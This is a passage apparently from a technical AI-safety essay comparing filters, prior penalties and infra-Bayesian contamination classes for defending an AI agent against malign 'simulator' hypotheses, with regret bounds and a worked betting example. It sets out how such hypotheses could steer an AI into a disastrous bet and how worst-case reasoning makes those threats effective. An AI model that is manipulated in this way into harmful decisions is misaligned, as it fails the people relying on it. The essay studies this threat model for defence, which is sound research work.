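To learn which hypothesis is true, the algorithm runs an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits, on average, if it is true and the market's forecast lies outside the range it allows. The total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and the forecasts have to move towards what the true hypothesis allows. Another bettor profits when the forecasts overestimate the AI's reward. With $n$ hypotheses, there is at least a $1-\delta$ chance that the total error, measured as squared Hellinger distance on a scale from 0 to 1 per round, never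 exceeds $\ln(2n/\delta)$, which is close to the bound for an ordinary Bayesian. For 1,000 hypotheses and a 99% chance, the limit is 12.2.

Appel and Kosoy obtain regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt N$ in two cases. One is the linear bandit, in which the AI repeatedly chooses among options and the constraints on the outcomes are linear. The other is a task made up of repeated episodes with a limited number of states and actions. The best earlier bound for the episodic task grew as $N^{2/3}$, so halving the average regret took eight times as many episodes. With the new bound, it takes about four times as many.

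These algorithms may need an impractical amount of computation. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found an efficient algorithm that achieves $\sqrt N$ regret in a version of the linear case where the options and the outcomes each fill a round ball. They had first proved a bound of $N^{2/3}$, which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, and even finding the best option when the true hypothesis is known is hard.

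The guarantees give little protection against S, even with unlimited computation. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so one disastrous decision adds at most 1 to the regret. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a bound proportional to $\sqrt N$ allows about 100 such losses in 10,000 rounds, and the simulators need only one. The episodic results also assume that every episode starts afresh, which excludes traps that last beyond an episode. The guarantees still require the true hypothesis, though only partly specified, to be on the list, so a filter that deletes it removes these guarantees as well.

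### Does ignorance justify pessimism?

The worst-case rule assumes that whatever the AI doesn't know will turn out as badly as possible. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine this assumption for AIXI, the idealised agent that weighs all computable environments. Some of the programs for these environments stop producing output, so their probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so a designer can't filter them all out.

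One interpretation of the missing probability is that the agent dies and receives no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter suggest another interpretation, in which the program does not specify what comes next. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, so the program describes a credal set.

Whether missing probability means death or ignorance can change which action the agent takes. In one example, a safe action always earns 1 unit. A risky action earns 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the output stops before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, the agent counts all later rewards as 0. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 2/3, and the agent chooses the safe one. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, in which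 every reward is 1, the smallest possible in this environment. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, and the agent chooses it. When a reward of zero is possible and none are negative, the two interpretations give the same values.

The worst case is therefore only as bad as the worst outcome on the designer's list. Wyeth and Hutter find that worst-case values have some computational advantages, since a program can approximate them from below in more cases. But they also say that treating the missing probability as ignorance "does not inherently justify pessimism", and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute it instead. The same criticism applies to infra-Bayesianism and contamination classes. Not knowing how much weight S deserves is a reason to consider a range of weights, but evaluating each action at its worst weight is a separate decision, and this decision makes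 threats effective.

### What each method has to know

The contamination class as described so far depends on the agent detector to define its trusted prior, so all three methods, including the filter and the penalty, rely on the detector. The table compares them on the even-odds bet at the critical moment. In the last column, the contamination class takes the filtered prior as its trusted part, sets $\varepsilon$ to the deleted weight and uses the worst-case rule.

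| | Filter | Ten-bit penalty | Contamination class |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | Which hypotheses can safely be treated as impossible | Which hypotheses the prior favours unfairly, and by how many bits | How much weight to distrust, and where it could belong |
| The detector flags S, and T is true | Gains 60% on average | Gains 60% on average | Doesn't bet |
| The detector flags S, and S is true | Loses its stake | Loses its stake | Doesn't bet |
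| The detector flags T by mistake, and T is true | Loses 60% on average | Loses 60% on average | Loses 60% on average |
| Can evidence restore what the detector flagged? | No | Yes | Its upper bound can rise, but its lower bound stays at zero |

The contamination class fails in the fourth row because S is now part of the trusted prior. Even if all of the 0.2 contamination goes to T, the usual picture has a probability of only 0.32. Betting against it appears to gain 36% even in the worst case, so the AI makes the bet that the simulators want.

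A designer can avoid this by using the original prior as the trusted prior, which requires no detector. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the posterior of T after 20 observations is then between 0.22 and 0.68, and the AI doesn't bet. But it will also decline every other bet on which T and S disagree this sharply, and no observation before the critical moment can change that.
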